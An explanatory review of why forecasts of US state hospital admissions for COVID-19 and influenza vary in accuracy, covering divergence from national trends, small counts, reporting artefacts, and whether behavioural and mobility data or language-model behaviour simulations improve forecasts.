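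So, at least for influenza, individual models can now beat the baseline in every state too. That season was a relatively favourable test because influenza usually returns each winter, which gives models past seasons to learn from, and this one was of moderate severity with a single national peak in late December. Even so, CDC found that performance fell when admissions were changing quickly. The ensemble's 95% intervals for the nation missed both the steep rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

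## Why states that depart from the national pattern are harder to forecast

The states that are hard to forecast change from wave to wave, and one proposed reason is that a state becomes harder to forecast while its wave is out of step with the nation's. In *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called PandemicLLM to predict whether hospitalisations in each state would rise, fall or stay level. When they tested it on the last months of 2022, its forecasts were weaker for states whose trends departed sharply from the national one, such as Wyoming, Maine and South Dakota. How much such a departure affects the forecast depends on where a model gets its information about the trend.

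### When the state and the nation move in opposite directions

Suppose a state has 1,000 admissions a week, falling by 15% a week, while the national total is rising by 20% a week. If both trends continue, the state's weekly admissions will be 1,000 × 0.85², or about 720, after two weeks. A forecaster who applies the national growth rate predicts 1,000 × 1.2² = 1,440, about twice the outcome. Repeating the last value gives 1,000, which is too high by about 280, so in this state using no trend is more accurate than using the national one.

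The logarithm of admissions rises by 0.18 a week nationally but falls by 0.16 a week in the state. A forecast that applies the national rate to the state has a log error that grows by about 0.34 every week. At four weeks, the forecast is about four times the actual number of admissions.

The same gap determines how fast the state's share of national admissions changes. In this example, the share shrinks by 29% a week, because 0.85/1.2 = 0.71. Plotting the share is a quick way to spot a diverging state. A forecaster can safely forecast the state's admissions as a share of the national forecast while that share stays constant, but the state's forecast needs its own trend once the share has moved in one direction for several weeks.

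### Why a shared model can avoid this error, and when it can't

A model with the same parameters for every state can still forecast the decline if it uses the state's own admissions. For example, a toy rule might predict that next week's change in any state will be 0.8 times last week's. Admissions in this state fell by 176 last week, from 1,176 to 1,000, so the rule predicts further falls of 141 and 113. These bring admissions to 746 after two weeks, which is within 4% of the outcome.

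The rule fails if the divergence hasn't yet appeared in the data. Suppose the state's admissions have been rising by 20% a week along with the nation's, have reached 1,000 this week and are about to fall by 15% a week. They rose by 167 in the last week, so the rule predicts 1,240 admissions in two weeks, but the outcome will again be about 720. A separate model fitted to this state alone would probably make a similar error, because the state's recent data show no sign of the coming fall.

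A shared model can also be wrong for a state because other states have determined its parameters. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020), which describes a model of cases in US states and counties, warns that places with high case counts dominate the learning when all locations have equal weight. Suppose a large state's admissions rose by 1,000 one week and 900 the next, while a small state's rose by 100 and then 30. The second rise was 0.9 times the first in the large state and 0.3 times the first in the small state. Fitting one factor to both states by least squares gives 0.89, because the small state has almost no influence, and the model predicts a second rise of 89 there instead of 30. Putting the two states' changes on an equal scale before fitting gives a factor of 0.6, which fits neither state.

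Adding national growth as an input creates a similar risk. If the model gives equal weight to the growth rates of the falling state and the rising nation, the two rates almost cancel out. The forecast for two weeks ahead is then 1,020, slightly less accurate than repeating the last value.

### What puts a state out of step

Differences in behaviour can change a state's growth rate, but a state can depart from the national pattern even if people behave the same everywhere. In the simplest case, its wave comes earlier or later than the nation's. A forecaster can recognise this because the state's curve matches the national one when shifted by a few weeks.

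When a state's wave runs later than the national one, forecasts suffer most between the two peaks, because national hospitalisations are falling while the state's are still rising. Before the national peak, national growth gives a good forecast for the state if both are rising at the same rate. Forecasters in a late state can at least use the national curve as a warning that their own peak may be coming, but those in a state that leads the country don't have that warning.

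Sometimes no shift in time will align a state's curve with the national one, because the state's wave grows faster or reaches a higher peak. If national admissions grow by 20% a week and the state's by 40%, a forecast based on national growth is 46% too low after four weeks. This problem is visible early because the state's share of national admissions rises throughout the climb. A difference in peak height is harder to anticipate. Two states can grow at the same rate until one of them peaks, so forecast errors stay small during the climb and then suddenly become large.

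New variants can make one state's admissions fall while another's rise. *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* (Srivastava, 2022) describes a model that contributed to the Hub and splits infections by variant. It assumes that, over a few months, the ratio of a new variant to an old one is multiplied by the same factor each week. Suppose the old variant causes 900 of a state's 1,000 weekly admissions and is falling by 20% a week, while the new one causes 100 and is growing by 60%. If those rates hold, the state's total admissions will fall for two weeks and then rise.

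| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 720 | 160 | 880 |
| 2 | 576 | 256 | 832 |
| 3 | 461 | 410 | 870 |
| 4 | 369 | 655 | 1,024 |

The total falls for two weeks and then rises, although neither variant's growth rate has changed. In an otherwise identical state where the new variant arrived two weeks earlier, admissions would already be at their low point and would rise during the same two weeks in which the first state's fell. Forecasters can look for this difference in timing by comparing the variant's share in the state with its national share. However, sequencing results arrive one to two weeks late, and Srivastava notes that dividing the samples among many lineages leaves few for each.

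A variant may also change the proportion of cases that lead to hospital admission. Nationally, Wang and colleagues found 13.4 reported cases per hospitalisation in the Delta wave and 28.5 in the Omicron wave, partly because people were testing at home. From 10,000 reported cases, a model would predict about 750 admissions using the Delta ratio and about 350 using the Omicron ratio. If Omicron reaches states on different dates, no single ratio will suit them all during the changeover.

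Information about variants can improve forecasts. Du and colleagues gave PandemicLLM a description of BQ.1, an Omicron subvariant that spread in autumn 2022, and estimates of its prevalence. The 13-billion-parameter version's three-week forecast error fell by an average of 28%. This result covers only one variant and is averaged over states, so it doesn't show whether the information helped most where BQ.1 arrived unusually early or late.

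Prior immunity slows growth because infected people can pass the virus only to those who are still susceptible. In a simple epidemic model, the number of people each case infects is proportional to the susceptible share of the population. If each case would infect two people when everyone is susceptible, the epidemic grows in a state where 60% of people are susceptible (2 × 0.6 = 1.2) and shrinks where 40% are (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). A forecaster might suspect prior immunity when hospitalisations grow more slowly in a state that recently had a large wave than in other states with the same variant.

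It is hard to confirm that differences in immunity make some states harder to forecast. Srivastava used antibody surveys that gave state estimates only once every two or three months, then switched to wastewater data in early 2022 as reinfections became more common. These data were inputs to the model and don't measure how much of the difference in forecast accuracy between states came from immunity.

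The evidence on regional seasons is weaker still. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) forecast virus levels in sewage, not hospital admissions, for four regions from March 2022 to September 2024. One week ahead, the best model's average error on CDC's wastewater activity scale was 0.80 in the Northeast and between 0.56 and 0.63 in the other regions. They suggest that harsh winters contributed to the Northeast's larger error, but they also list old sewers in which rain dilutes the samples, commuters and tourists, variant turnover and uneven surveillance as possible causes, and they tested none of these explanations.

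Measurement noise seems at least as likely an explanation as a regional season. At four weeks ahead, the best model's error was 1.00 in the Northeast and 0.94 to 1.03 elsewhere, so the Northeast's disadvantage had almost disappeared. If the models' growth rates for the region had been wrong, the disadvantage should have increased with the forecast horizon. Each model also used only the latest ten weeks of data, too few to learn an annual pattern. A state that departed from the national curve in the same months every year would be better evidence for a regional season.

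Small counts can make a state appear to diverge when it is following the nation exactly. If expected admissions rise by 20%, from 16 to about 19, the observed count will still fall about one time in four through chance (Poisson) variation. In a state where expected admissions rise from 1,600 to 1,920, this will practically never happen. Apparent turns caused by chance rarely last, so when a small state changes direction every week or two, the changes are probably noise.

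Changes in reporting can also make a state harder to forecast. Srivastava notes that Florida sometimes reported cases only once in two weeks, while other states reported every weekday. If a state has a steady 700 cases a week but reports every two weeks, its weekly count alternates between 0 and 1,400. Wang and colleagues used a seven-day average to smooth out weekend dips and the spikes that followed, but such an average can't remove a two-week cycle. Srivastava's program processed every state's data the same way and made its forecasts without human intervention, so anomalies occasionally produced strange forecasts.

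Late hospital reports cause a more gradual error. If admissions are steady at 1,000 but only 800 have been reported to CDC by the deadline, admissions seem to have fallen by 20%, and the toy rule predicts 640 for the following week. Such an artefact usually appears in one data series but not in others, such as wastewater or emergency visits. It also shrinks or disappears in later versions of the data.

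### Omicron in January 2022, and the first wave

Wang and colleagues examined forecasts made on 3 January 2022 for six states, chosen for their population and hospitalisation numbers. They describe the Omicron wave as already declining in the eastern states but yet to peak in California and Texas. The national total peaked in mid-January. National growth was therefore a poor guide to the eastern states, much as in the worked example, and the national peak would soon be a poor guide to any state still climbing.

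California and Texas have more admissions than almost any other state, so chance can't explain this divergence. Timing alone doesn't explain the forecast errors, because all the models in the comparison, including the researchers' neural network, tended to overestimate admissions at the peak. The errors were largest for the Hub's two ensembles in populous states. The turn was hard to anticipate everywhere, and because the peaks were staggered, forecasters faced the problem at different times in different states.

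Some states had escaped early predictions in 2020 even though forecasters fitted a separate curve to each of them. Tang, Tang and Wang (2020), in *The values and limitations of mathematical modelling to COVID-19 in the world*, calculated the daily growth rate of cumulative cases in each place and assumed that it would decay exponentially. They estimated the rate of decay from 7 to 10 days of data. If the growth rate starts at $g_0$ and decays at rate $k$, cumulative cases follow approximately

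$$N(t) = N_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{g_0}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)\right].$$

As $t$ increases, the term $e^{-kt}$ goes to zero and the curve levels off. The model can therefore describe a single wave that fades, but not a long plateau or a second rise.

| State | Predicted cases by 30 June 2020 | Actual cases | Excess over prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 136,752 | 143,184 | 5% |
| New Jersey | 162,070 | 171,637 | 6% |
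| Michigan | 44,474 | 70,725 | 59% |
| Nevada | 7,816 | 18,591 | 138% |
| California | 47,403 | 232,274 | 390% |

After the predicted peak, daily cases stayed level in Michigan and kept rising in Nevada and California. Reported cases depend on how many people get tested, so these errors can't be compared with errors in admissions forecasts. But they show that using a separate model for each state doesn't prevent errors when the model assumes the wrong shape for the wave.

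### Diagnosing a poor state score

To find out why forecasts for a state score badly, a forecaster can start by comparing the state's weekly growth with the nation's. The two series of log changes can be correlated first for the same weeks, then with the state's series shifted by one to four weeks in either direction. A high correlation without a shift means the state's growth rises and falls with the nation's. If the correlation is highest when the state's series is moved two weeks earlier, the state is probably following the nation with a two-week delay. A low correlation at every shift suggests that the state had a different kind of wave or that its data are noisy.

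Correlating growth is safer than correlating the number of admissions, because admissions in any two states with winter peaks and quiet summers will correlate over a year. Repeating the calculation for each wave also helps, as a state that lagged in one may lead in the next. So does plotting the difference between state and national growth, since a state that always grows faster than the nation can still correlate perfectly with it. The latest revised data are best for establishing what happened, while the data as first published show whether anyone could have seen it at the time.

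*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* labels each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or low point, based on the estimated number of people each case was infecting. It compares the logarithm of the WIS between these phases, adjusting for the forecast horizon and the number of cases. Most teams' case forecasts were worst in rising phases and next worst in falling ones. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

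Forecasts of a clear rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, so many models predicted growth just as it was ending. A forecaster checking for this pattern in one state should use that state's own phases. With national phases, the falling state in the worked example would count as rising, and its overpredictions would look like a problem with forecasting growth.

Splitting the WIS into width, underprediction and overprediction shows what kind of error the model made. The table below splits the scores of three forecasts for the falling state, where the outcome was 720. The 80% intervals are invented for illustration. The error of the median counts towards overprediction or underprediction.

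| Basis of the forecast | Median | 80% interval | Width | Under-prediction | Over-prediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National growth | 1,440 | 1,200–1,730 | 35 | 0 | 560 | 595 |
| Last value | 1,000 | 750–1,330 | 39 | 0 | 113 | 152 |
| State's own trend | 746 | 600–920 | 21 | 0 | 9 | 30 |

Nearly all of the first forecast's score comes from overprediction, so narrower intervals would not have helped. The split is more useful when combined with the phases. A model that reacts too slowly will underpredict while admissions rise and overpredict while they fall. A model that overpredicts mainly in weeks when admissions are falling in the state but rising nationally probably gives national data too much weight. Penalties in both directions that are unrelated to the phase suggest chance or faulty reports.

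Wang and colleagues published this split for the Hub ensemble's 28-day forecasts, averaged over all states.

| Part of the ensemble's WIS | Delta wave | Omicron wave |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 12.8 | 18.9 |
| Underprediction | 11.4 | 24.1 |
| Overprediction | 8.8 | 28.8 |

Overprediction more than tripled, while the width increased by only about half. This is consistent with the ensemble continuing to forecast high admissions after states had passed their peaks. But the averages combine states that peaked early with states that peaked late, so the same split would be needed for each state to show whether the ensemble did worse in states that departed from the national pattern.

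A model can also score worse than the baseline because its prediction intervals are too narrow. Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams' case forecasts in rising and falling phases only because its intervals were wider. A model may therefore predict the direction of change correctly and still score worse than the baseline if its intervals understate the uncertainty about how fast the change will be.

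### Could small populations and bad data explain the gap?

States with small populations have noisy counts, so they could score badly whether or not they diverge from the national pattern. The results of Du and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. They scored forecasts by a weighted squared error for the predicted trend category, where lower is better. One week ahead, the error averaged 0.72 nationally, but the three worst states were Delaware (1.46), Wyoming (1.32) and Vermont (1.31). All three have about a million residents or fewer, and only Wyoming is also among the study's examples of diverging states. Du and colleagues proposed divergence as an interpretation of their results and did not adjust for population.

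Population can't be the whole explanation. The best one-week scores were in Iowa (0.31), Idaho (0.41) and Utah (0.48), which have far fewer people than California or Texas. Each state has only 16 weeks of forecasts, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Small counts increase both a state's apparent divergence from the national pattern and its forecast error, so the two would be correlated across states even if real divergence did not make forecasting harder. In a state with 16 expected admissions a week, chance alone gives weekly log growth a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/16} = 0.35$. That is as large as the gap in the worked example, where the state and the nation were moving in opposite directions. In a state with 1,600 expected admissions a week, the standard deviation is about 0.035.

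Reporting problems don't account for the poor scores of case forecasts in rising and falling phases. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weeks whose counts had later been revised, and the results hardly changed. The results were also similar when they excluded outliers, which affected 686 of 27,489 combinations of week and place, along with the week after each outlier. These checks concerned differences between phases, so faulty data could still explain why forecasts for a particular state were poor.

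In the same study, neighbouring states tended to have similar relative scores. The Hub ensemble's scores had a Moran's I of 0.36, where a value close to zero means no spatial clustering. A regional wave that the models missed would produce this pattern. Population size might also produce it, because several of the least populous states are next to one another in northern New England and on the northern plains.

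The evidence favours chance variation in small counts as the main explanation for the smallest states, and changes of trend for the larger ones. Size cannot explain why California and Texas were hard to forecast in January 2022, or why the Hub ensemble did worse than a naive forecast for admissions in Alabama and Mississippi in 2021. But neither case shows how much of the difficulty came from departing from the national pattern and how much came from rapid change, which makes forecasts worse even when all states move together.

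Comparing a state with itself comes closer to isolating the effect of departing from the national pattern. Among weeks when hospitalisations were falling in the state, the forecaster can compare its relative WIS when they were also falling nationally with its relative WIS when they were rising nationally. The state's population and epidemic phase are then the same in both groups, and the speed of the decline and the quality of the reports should be similar. If the scores are equally poor in both groups, a model that responds better to regional differences is unlikely to improve them.

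## What differences in behaviour can and cannot explain

Behaviour can move a state's admissions away from the national trend. Contacts, travel and masks affect how many people catch the virus, and vaccination lowers the share of infected people who need hospital care. Testing and care-seeking also affect the data that forecasters work from. Forecasts go wrong when behaviour changes in ways the model doesn't account for, so a state isn't hard to forecast merely because its residents behave differently from people elsewhere.

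### How a change in behaviour becomes a forecast error

If people in one state always have a fifth fewer contacts than people in another, the epidemic grows more slowly there. Past admissions already reflect this, so even a simple extrapolation takes it into account. Much the same is true of differences in vaccination rates. *Association between vaccination rates and COVID-19 health outcomes in the United States* (Du, Saiyed and Gardner, 2024) compared 48 states between April 2021 and March 2022. The states' ranking by vaccination rate stayed fairly stable, while their rankings by testing, policy, recent infections and visits to gyms or universities shifted much more.

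A forecasting model can do without vaccination data. Wang and colleagues left these data out of the neural network they tested on the Delta and Omicron waves, partly because the state figures had gaps. They also argued that a well-vaccinated state has fewer admissions per infection, and that its admissions series already reflects this.

A recent or future change in behaviour is harder for a forecast to account for. Suppose people suddenly cut their contacts by a quarter in a state with 1,000 admissions a week, growing by 20% a week. In a simple model where each infected person infects others a week later, in proportion to contacts, the weekly growth factor falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Admissions respond after a delay, which Du and colleagues take to be two weeks, with one week for incubation and one from first symptoms to hospital. The table shows the effect of that delay.

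| Weeks ahead | Forecast that continues the trend | Outcome if contacts fall on the forecast date | Outcome if contacts fell two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 810 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 729 |
| 4 | 2,074 | 1,166 | 656 |

If contacts fall on the forecast date, the forecast is right for two weeks but 78% too high by the fourth week. The forecaster could not have seen this change in the data and would have had to predict it. If contacts fell two weeks before the forecast date, the forecast is already a third too high in the first week, but the forecaster might have seen the change in phone records or surveys before it affected admissions. Data on current behaviour can therefore improve forecasts when behaviour has already changed, mostly at short horizons.

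Testing can cause errors even when the epidemic hasn't changed, because a switch to home tests lowers reported cases without lowering admissions.

### Caution that rises with admissions

Some changes in behaviour are responses to the epidemic itself. *Global to USA County Scale Analysis of Weather, Urban Density, Mobility, Homestay* describes a feedback in spring 2020, when rising case numbers led Americans to travel less and stay at home more, which slowed the spread. *Association of Mobile Phone Location Data Indications of Travel and Stay-at-Home Mandates* found that by 10 April 2020 people had generally cut their daily travel more in states where confirmed cases were growing faster. The correlation was −0.59 (95% confidence interval −0.74 to −0.37). Hard-hit states also issued stay-at-home orders, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the reduction was voluntary.

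Two states that look identical on the forecast date can diverge if people respond differently to rising admissions. Suppose both have 1,000 admissions a week, growing by 20% a week. In the first, people take no notice of the numbers, and admissions reach 2,074 after four weeks. In the second, people respond, and every additional 100 admissions lowers the weekly growth factor by 0.05. If we ignore the delay between infection and admission, weekly admissions there rise to 1,200, 1,320, 1,373 and then 1,391. A model that extrapolates recent growth in the same way everywhere will be about right in the first state and 49% too high in the second.

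If people reacted in the same way in every wave, a model could learn each state's reaction from its earlier waves. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* took a step towards this by fitting feedback parameters to all 50 states and 110 countries. The parameters correlated with observed mobility, but also with the share of the population that had become immune. Caution and immunity are hard to tell apart because both slow an epidemic as infections accumulate. A forecaster who mistakes one for the other may predict the current wave accurately but not the next, because caution can fade once admissions fall, while immunity lasts longer but may offer little protection against a new variant.

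The reaction also changed over time. By late March 2020, at least 90% of states had closed schools or businesses, restricted gatherings or told people to stay at home, according to *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023). A year later, fewer than 10% had any of these measures in force. In between, Democratic-leaning states tended to keep mandates longer and were more likely to bring them back when infections surged. A forecasting rule based on the first wave would therefore have suited few states by the third.

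### How much states differed

Bollyky and colleagues give the broadest estimates of how behaviour related to infections in the 50 states and Washington DC. They measured masking as the share of adults who said they always wore a mask when leaving home, and used phone location data to measure mobility. For each factor, they estimated how many fewer infections the state with the least protective behaviour would have had if it had matched the state with the most.

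| Factor | Least protective state | Most protective state | Estimated reduction in infections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask use | Wyoming | Hawaii | 38% | 8–69% |
| Reduced mobility | South Dakota | California | 37% | 0–69% |
| Vaccination | Alabama | Vermont | 30% | 3–55% |
| Policy mandates | Oklahoma | California | 32% | 2–63% |

These effects are large, but they come from comparing extremes, and the intervals run from almost nothing to more than half of all infections. The figures also can't be added together. Bollyky and colleagues analysed each factor separately because several were closely correlated, so the same difference between two states may appear in more than one row.

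The estimates also cover totals over many months, whereas forecast errors depend on week-to-week changes. A state with 38% fewer infections every week would have a lower curve of the same shape. Unless its counts became very small, a model would forecast them just as well in relative terms.

Behaviour was linked less strongly to severe illness than to infections. Vaccination was associated with fewer deaths, but masking, mobility and the overall use of mandates were not. If Alabama had matched Vermont's vaccination rate, it would have had an estimated 35% fewer deaths (1–61%). Bollyky and colleagues suggest that older and sicker people may have protected themselves whatever their state's rules were. If so, behaviour averaged over a whole state is a poor guide to admissions, which depend heavily on how the most vulnerable people behave. The study's infection estimates also stop on 15 December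 2021, before the wave in which admissions forecasts were least accurate.

Du and colleagues did include Omicron in their study of hospital admissions per reported case. To remove national trends, they divided each state's weekly value by the average across states, so a state with 60% of its population vaccinated when the average was 50% scored 1.2. They then fitted separate models to the pre-Delta, Delta and Omicron waves. In all three waves, states with more vaccination or more infections in the previous 4 to 16 weeks had fewer admissions per case, and recent infection had the largest effect.

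The associations with activity measures were less consistent. Before Delta, more gym visits were associated with more admissions per case, but the association was not significant in the later waves. For visits to doctors and medical centres, the association changed from negative to positive. Du and colleagues suggest that people had become used to managing mild illness at home, so those who still sought care were sicker. If that is right, the same number of visits reflected sicker patients in 2022 than in early 2021, and a model trained on the earlier period would apply the wrong relationship between visits and admissions.

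The models explained between 47% and 72% of the variation (measured as deviance) in admissions per case. They explained less than 40% of the variation in reported cases per resident in every wave, and only 17% during Omicron, when vaccination was no longer clearly associated with case rates. So behaviour, policy, immunity and demography together left most of the differences in Omicron case rates unexplained.

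Mobility was most informative in the first weeks of the pandemic. Li, Rudolph and Mennis (2020), in *Association Between Population Mobility Reductions and New COVID-19 Diagnoses*, found that between February and April 2020, less movement outside the home was followed 11 days later by slower case growth in most US counties, especially urban ones. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña* describes US research that found a similar delay of 9 to 12 days in early 2020, but no linear association between mobility and case growth after April.

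In *It's complicated*, Jewell, Futoma and colleagues (2021) followed US counties for a year and found that the association between mobility and infection rates varied considerably between places and over time. Sharp drops in mobility often coincided with falling infection rates in the most populous counties in spring 2020, but mobility was not a reliable leading indicator overall. Their less flexible models averaged over local effects and hid much of this variation. A pooled forecasting model with one coefficient for mobility would hide it in the same way.

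One explanation is that phones record movement, which is only loosely related to infectious contact. A masked trip to a supermarket and an evening in a crowded bar may look much the same in phone data. *Novel mobility index tracks COVID-19 transmission following stay-at-home orders* found that in Illinois, Ohio, Michigan and Indiana, the share of phones leaving home was not associated with new cases after stay-at-home orders expired, although an index combining several measures of movement was.

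### Separating behaviour from what varies with it

The effect of masks is hard to separate from other differences between states. Hawaii, which had the highest mask use, is a group of islands with a mild climate, while Wyoming, which had the lowest, is cold, landlocked and thinly populated. The main infection estimates by Bollyky and colleagues adjust only for population density, so any effect of climate or isolation could appear as an effect of masks.

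Adjusting for age and health can reverse how states compare on COVID-19 deaths. Utah had 219 deaths per 100,000 people up to July 2022, well below the national rate of 372, but adjusting for its young and healthy population raises the figure to 467. The same adjustment lowers West Virginia's rate from 575, the highest in the country, to 322. Utah's lower unadjusted rate is therefore not evidence that its people were more cautious than West Virginia's. Poverty, education, access to health care and trust in other people varied together, and Bollyky and colleagues advise treating them as a package of traits rather than as separate causes.

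The effect of immunity is especially hard to separate from that of behaviour because immunity partly results from earlier behaviour. A state that takes few precautions may have a large wave, then a smaller one a few months later because so many residents have recently been infected. In data from the second wave alone, taking few precautions would appear to protect people.

The effects of policy and behaviour are also hard to separate, because a mandate may change what people do or may arrive after they have already become more careful. Fischer, Adrien and colleagues (2021), in *Mask adherence and rate of COVID-19 across the United States*, compared each state's mask policy and mask use in one month with its case rate in the next. Measuring behaviour before cases makes it less likely that the cases caused the masking, but it does not account for other differences between states.

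A stronger design compares changes instead of levels. Suppose two neighbouring states both have cases falling by 10% a week. One lifts its mask rule and its cases start rising by 5% a week, while the other keeps its rule and its decline slows to 2% a week. Growth rose by 15 percentage points in the first state and by 8 in the second, so the estimated effect of lifting the rule is 7 points. Age, climate and politics hardly change within a month, so they drop out of the comparison. This still assumes that both states would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which fails if a new variant reaches one of them first or if officials lifted the rule because they expected cases to fall. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing counties on either side of a state border, checking that growth rates moved in parallel beforehand, and measuring whether people stopped wearing masks.

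Few studies have used designs of this strength. *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2* reviewed 79 studies, of which 61 reported a benefit from masks or mask policies. Only three were randomised trials and five were quasi-experiments, which use a change that researchers didn't control. All eight found a benefit. These results are reasonable evidence that masks reduce infections, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference between states such as Wyoming and Hawaii is due to masks.

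### Whether behavioural data improve forecasts

An input can be useful in a forecast without being a cause. It only has to contain information that past cases or admissions don't. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested this with case forecasts for 306 hospital referral regions, groups of counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. Their model for quantile $\tau$ was

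$$Q_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+a}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\,Y_{\ell,t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\,X_{\ell,t-7j}.$$

Here $Y_{\ell,t}$ is the average daily number of cases per 100,000 people in region $\ell$ over the week up to day $t$, $a$ is the forecast horizon, from 7 to 21 days, and $X$ is one additional indicator. The model uses the current values of $Y$ and $X$ and their values one and two weeks earlier. Setting every $\gamma_j$ to zero gives a plain autoregression, so comparing the two models shows what the indicator adds. The researchers used the same coefficients for all regions and refitted them for each forecast date on the latest 21 days.

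Researchers tested five indicators, one at a time. Three were based on insurance claims for doctor visits, one on a Facebook survey that asked whether people knew someone ill nearby, and one on Google searches for loss of smell or taste. From June to December 2020, most of them improved the forecasts modestly. The best models had an average WIS about 20% lower than the baseline's at short horizons and about 10% lower at three weeks. The plain autoregression, which used no indicators, also beat the baseline, so the indicators account for only part of that improvement. Replacing them with random noise gave essentially no gain, which suggests that their contribution was real.

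The gains came mainly when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising by at least 25% a week, only the model with Google searches did better on average than the autoregression, and two of the claims-based models did notably worse. Even the Google result may be too favourable. McDonald and colleagues used only data available at the time for the other indicators, but for Google they used final values with no delay, although Google's figures arrived at least a week late throughout 2020. They found that using final data can make results look up to 10% better.

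The benefit was less clear for state forecasts. State counts are less noisy than those of smaller regions, so the autoregression was already better and left less room for improvement. Using a single set of coefficients for all locations may also have made the indicators less useful, since the same level of searches or doctors' visits corresponds to different levels of COVID-19 in different places. McDonald and colleagues expect that location-specific effects would help.

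All five indicators mostly detect people who are already ill, so they can give a few days' warning of cases. They are little help in predicting whether residents will soon change how much contact they have with others.

The results for admissions conflict. Wang and colleagues, who developed ARGO, attribute much of its accuracy to Google searches and say it was the only model in their comparison to capture the national peaks of April and September 2021. Its national error was 39% lower than that of an autoregression on past admissions at one week, and 14% lower at two weeks. Searches cannot account for all of this improvement, because ARGO also uses cases and vaccination rates. The smaller improvement at two weeks fits the developers' observation that search data lose their value at longer horizons, as most of the chosen searches preceded admissions by only 4 to 9 days.

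Wang and colleagues, who built the neural network, also tried using Google searches but then dropped them. Searches improved the forecasts slightly while admissions were rising, and searches for symptoms helped more than general terms such as "coronavirus". At the peak and during the decline, searches made the forecasts worse. The team suspects that influenza caused these later errors, since people search for cough and fever whichever virus they have.

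The timing of the two tests may explain some of the disagreement. The peaks that ARGO captured fell in April and September, outside the usual influenza season, whereas Omicron peaked in January, after ARGO's test had ended. ARGO is also refitted every week, so it can drop a search term that has stopped working, while the neural network was trained on 15 months of data. Search data seem worth testing as an aid to short-range forecasts when admissions are rising, but forecasters should be ready to drop them near a peak.

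ARGO uses national search volumes for every state, so its search data can't show how behaviour differs between states. The model can give the searches more weight in Ohio than in Utah, but it can't detect that people in Ohio have become more worried this week while people in Utah have not.

Mobility data have also improved some forecasts. Nazir, Shorfuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 new cases using NBEATS deep learning and mobility data*, reduced the errors of a neural network by adding Google and Apple mobility reports. However, they forecast national case counts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Russia, and compared their model with other neural networks instead of a simple baseline. The result is therefore weak evidence about admissions in individual states. Many of the mobility datasets that companies released during the pandemic are also no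 longer available.

### Simulating how people will respond

Mobility data end at the forecast date, so a forecaster who relies on them has to assume that people will carry on as they are. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how people's behaviour would change. Their system, GABLE, starts from contact diaries kept by French people before the pandemic. A language model receives each diary with the person's age, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and predicts which contacts that person would keep. GABLE combines these predictions into a table of contacts between age groups, which drives a model of transmission and hospital admissions. The projected admissions are then fed back to the language model to generate the following week's contacts, so the forecast includes the feedback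 between admissions and caution.

The simulated contacts were plausible. Before the pandemic, people had 12.7 contacts a day on average. For the first lockdown, simulations with three language models gave averages between 3.2 and 3.7, and an estimate from mobility data gave 3.4.

Mao and colleagues then made four-week forecasts of French admissions, starting from 13 consecutive weekly dates between mid-September and early December 2020. GABLE's average WIS was 1,298. The same transmission model scored 2,443 with contacts held at their latest mobility-based level, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. At one week, GABLE and the best statistical method scored about the same (782 and 781). At two to four weeks, GABLE's score was roughly half that of the mobility-based version. We would expect this pattern if the advantage came from predicting behaviour, because changes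 in contacts take time to affect admissions.

The largest errors came in forecasts from the weeks beginning 12 and 26 October, when the second national lockdown fell inside the forecast window. GABLE kept restrictions unchanged in these forecasts. It simulated 1.5 and 1.4 times as many contacts as it did later with the actual policies, and its admissions forecasts were too high. In a separate simulation, keeping the late-October measures instead of locking down led to 46% more admissions over four weeks. Missing a single policy decision can therefore matter more than most differences between forecasting models. When Mao and colleagues supplied the actual policies in advance, the average error still grew from 3% at one week to 22% at four.

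The gain may not have required a language model. The comparison shows that adapting contacts works better than keeping them constant, as the mobility-based version did. A simple rule that lowers contacts as admissions rise might have achieved much of the same benefit, but Mao and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison. The language model may also have learned about France's autumn wave in training. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and changing how much the prompts revealed made little difference, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out prior knowledge.

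The test doesn't show whether simulated behaviour helps most in the US states that are hardest to forecast, mainly because Mao and colleagues didn't compare regions. It also covers only one country and one wave, and its 13 forecast windows overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 13 independent trials. France's lockdown was national, whereas American governors made separate decisions at different times, and residents complied to different degrees. A US version would need contact diaries that represent each state and some way to anticipate its governor's decisions. PandemicLLM, which takes descriptions of state policies as input, addresses part of this problem, but it too can only use policies that have already been announced.

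### A plausible cause of differences in accuracy

Behaviour clearly affects infections, and vaccination is consistently linked to fewer admissions per case. Behaviour is also a plausible cause of the differences in forecast accuracy between states, but nobody has yet shown this. The studies that measured behaviour across states didn't score forecasts, and the forecasting studies didn't check whether errors were largest where behaviour changed most.

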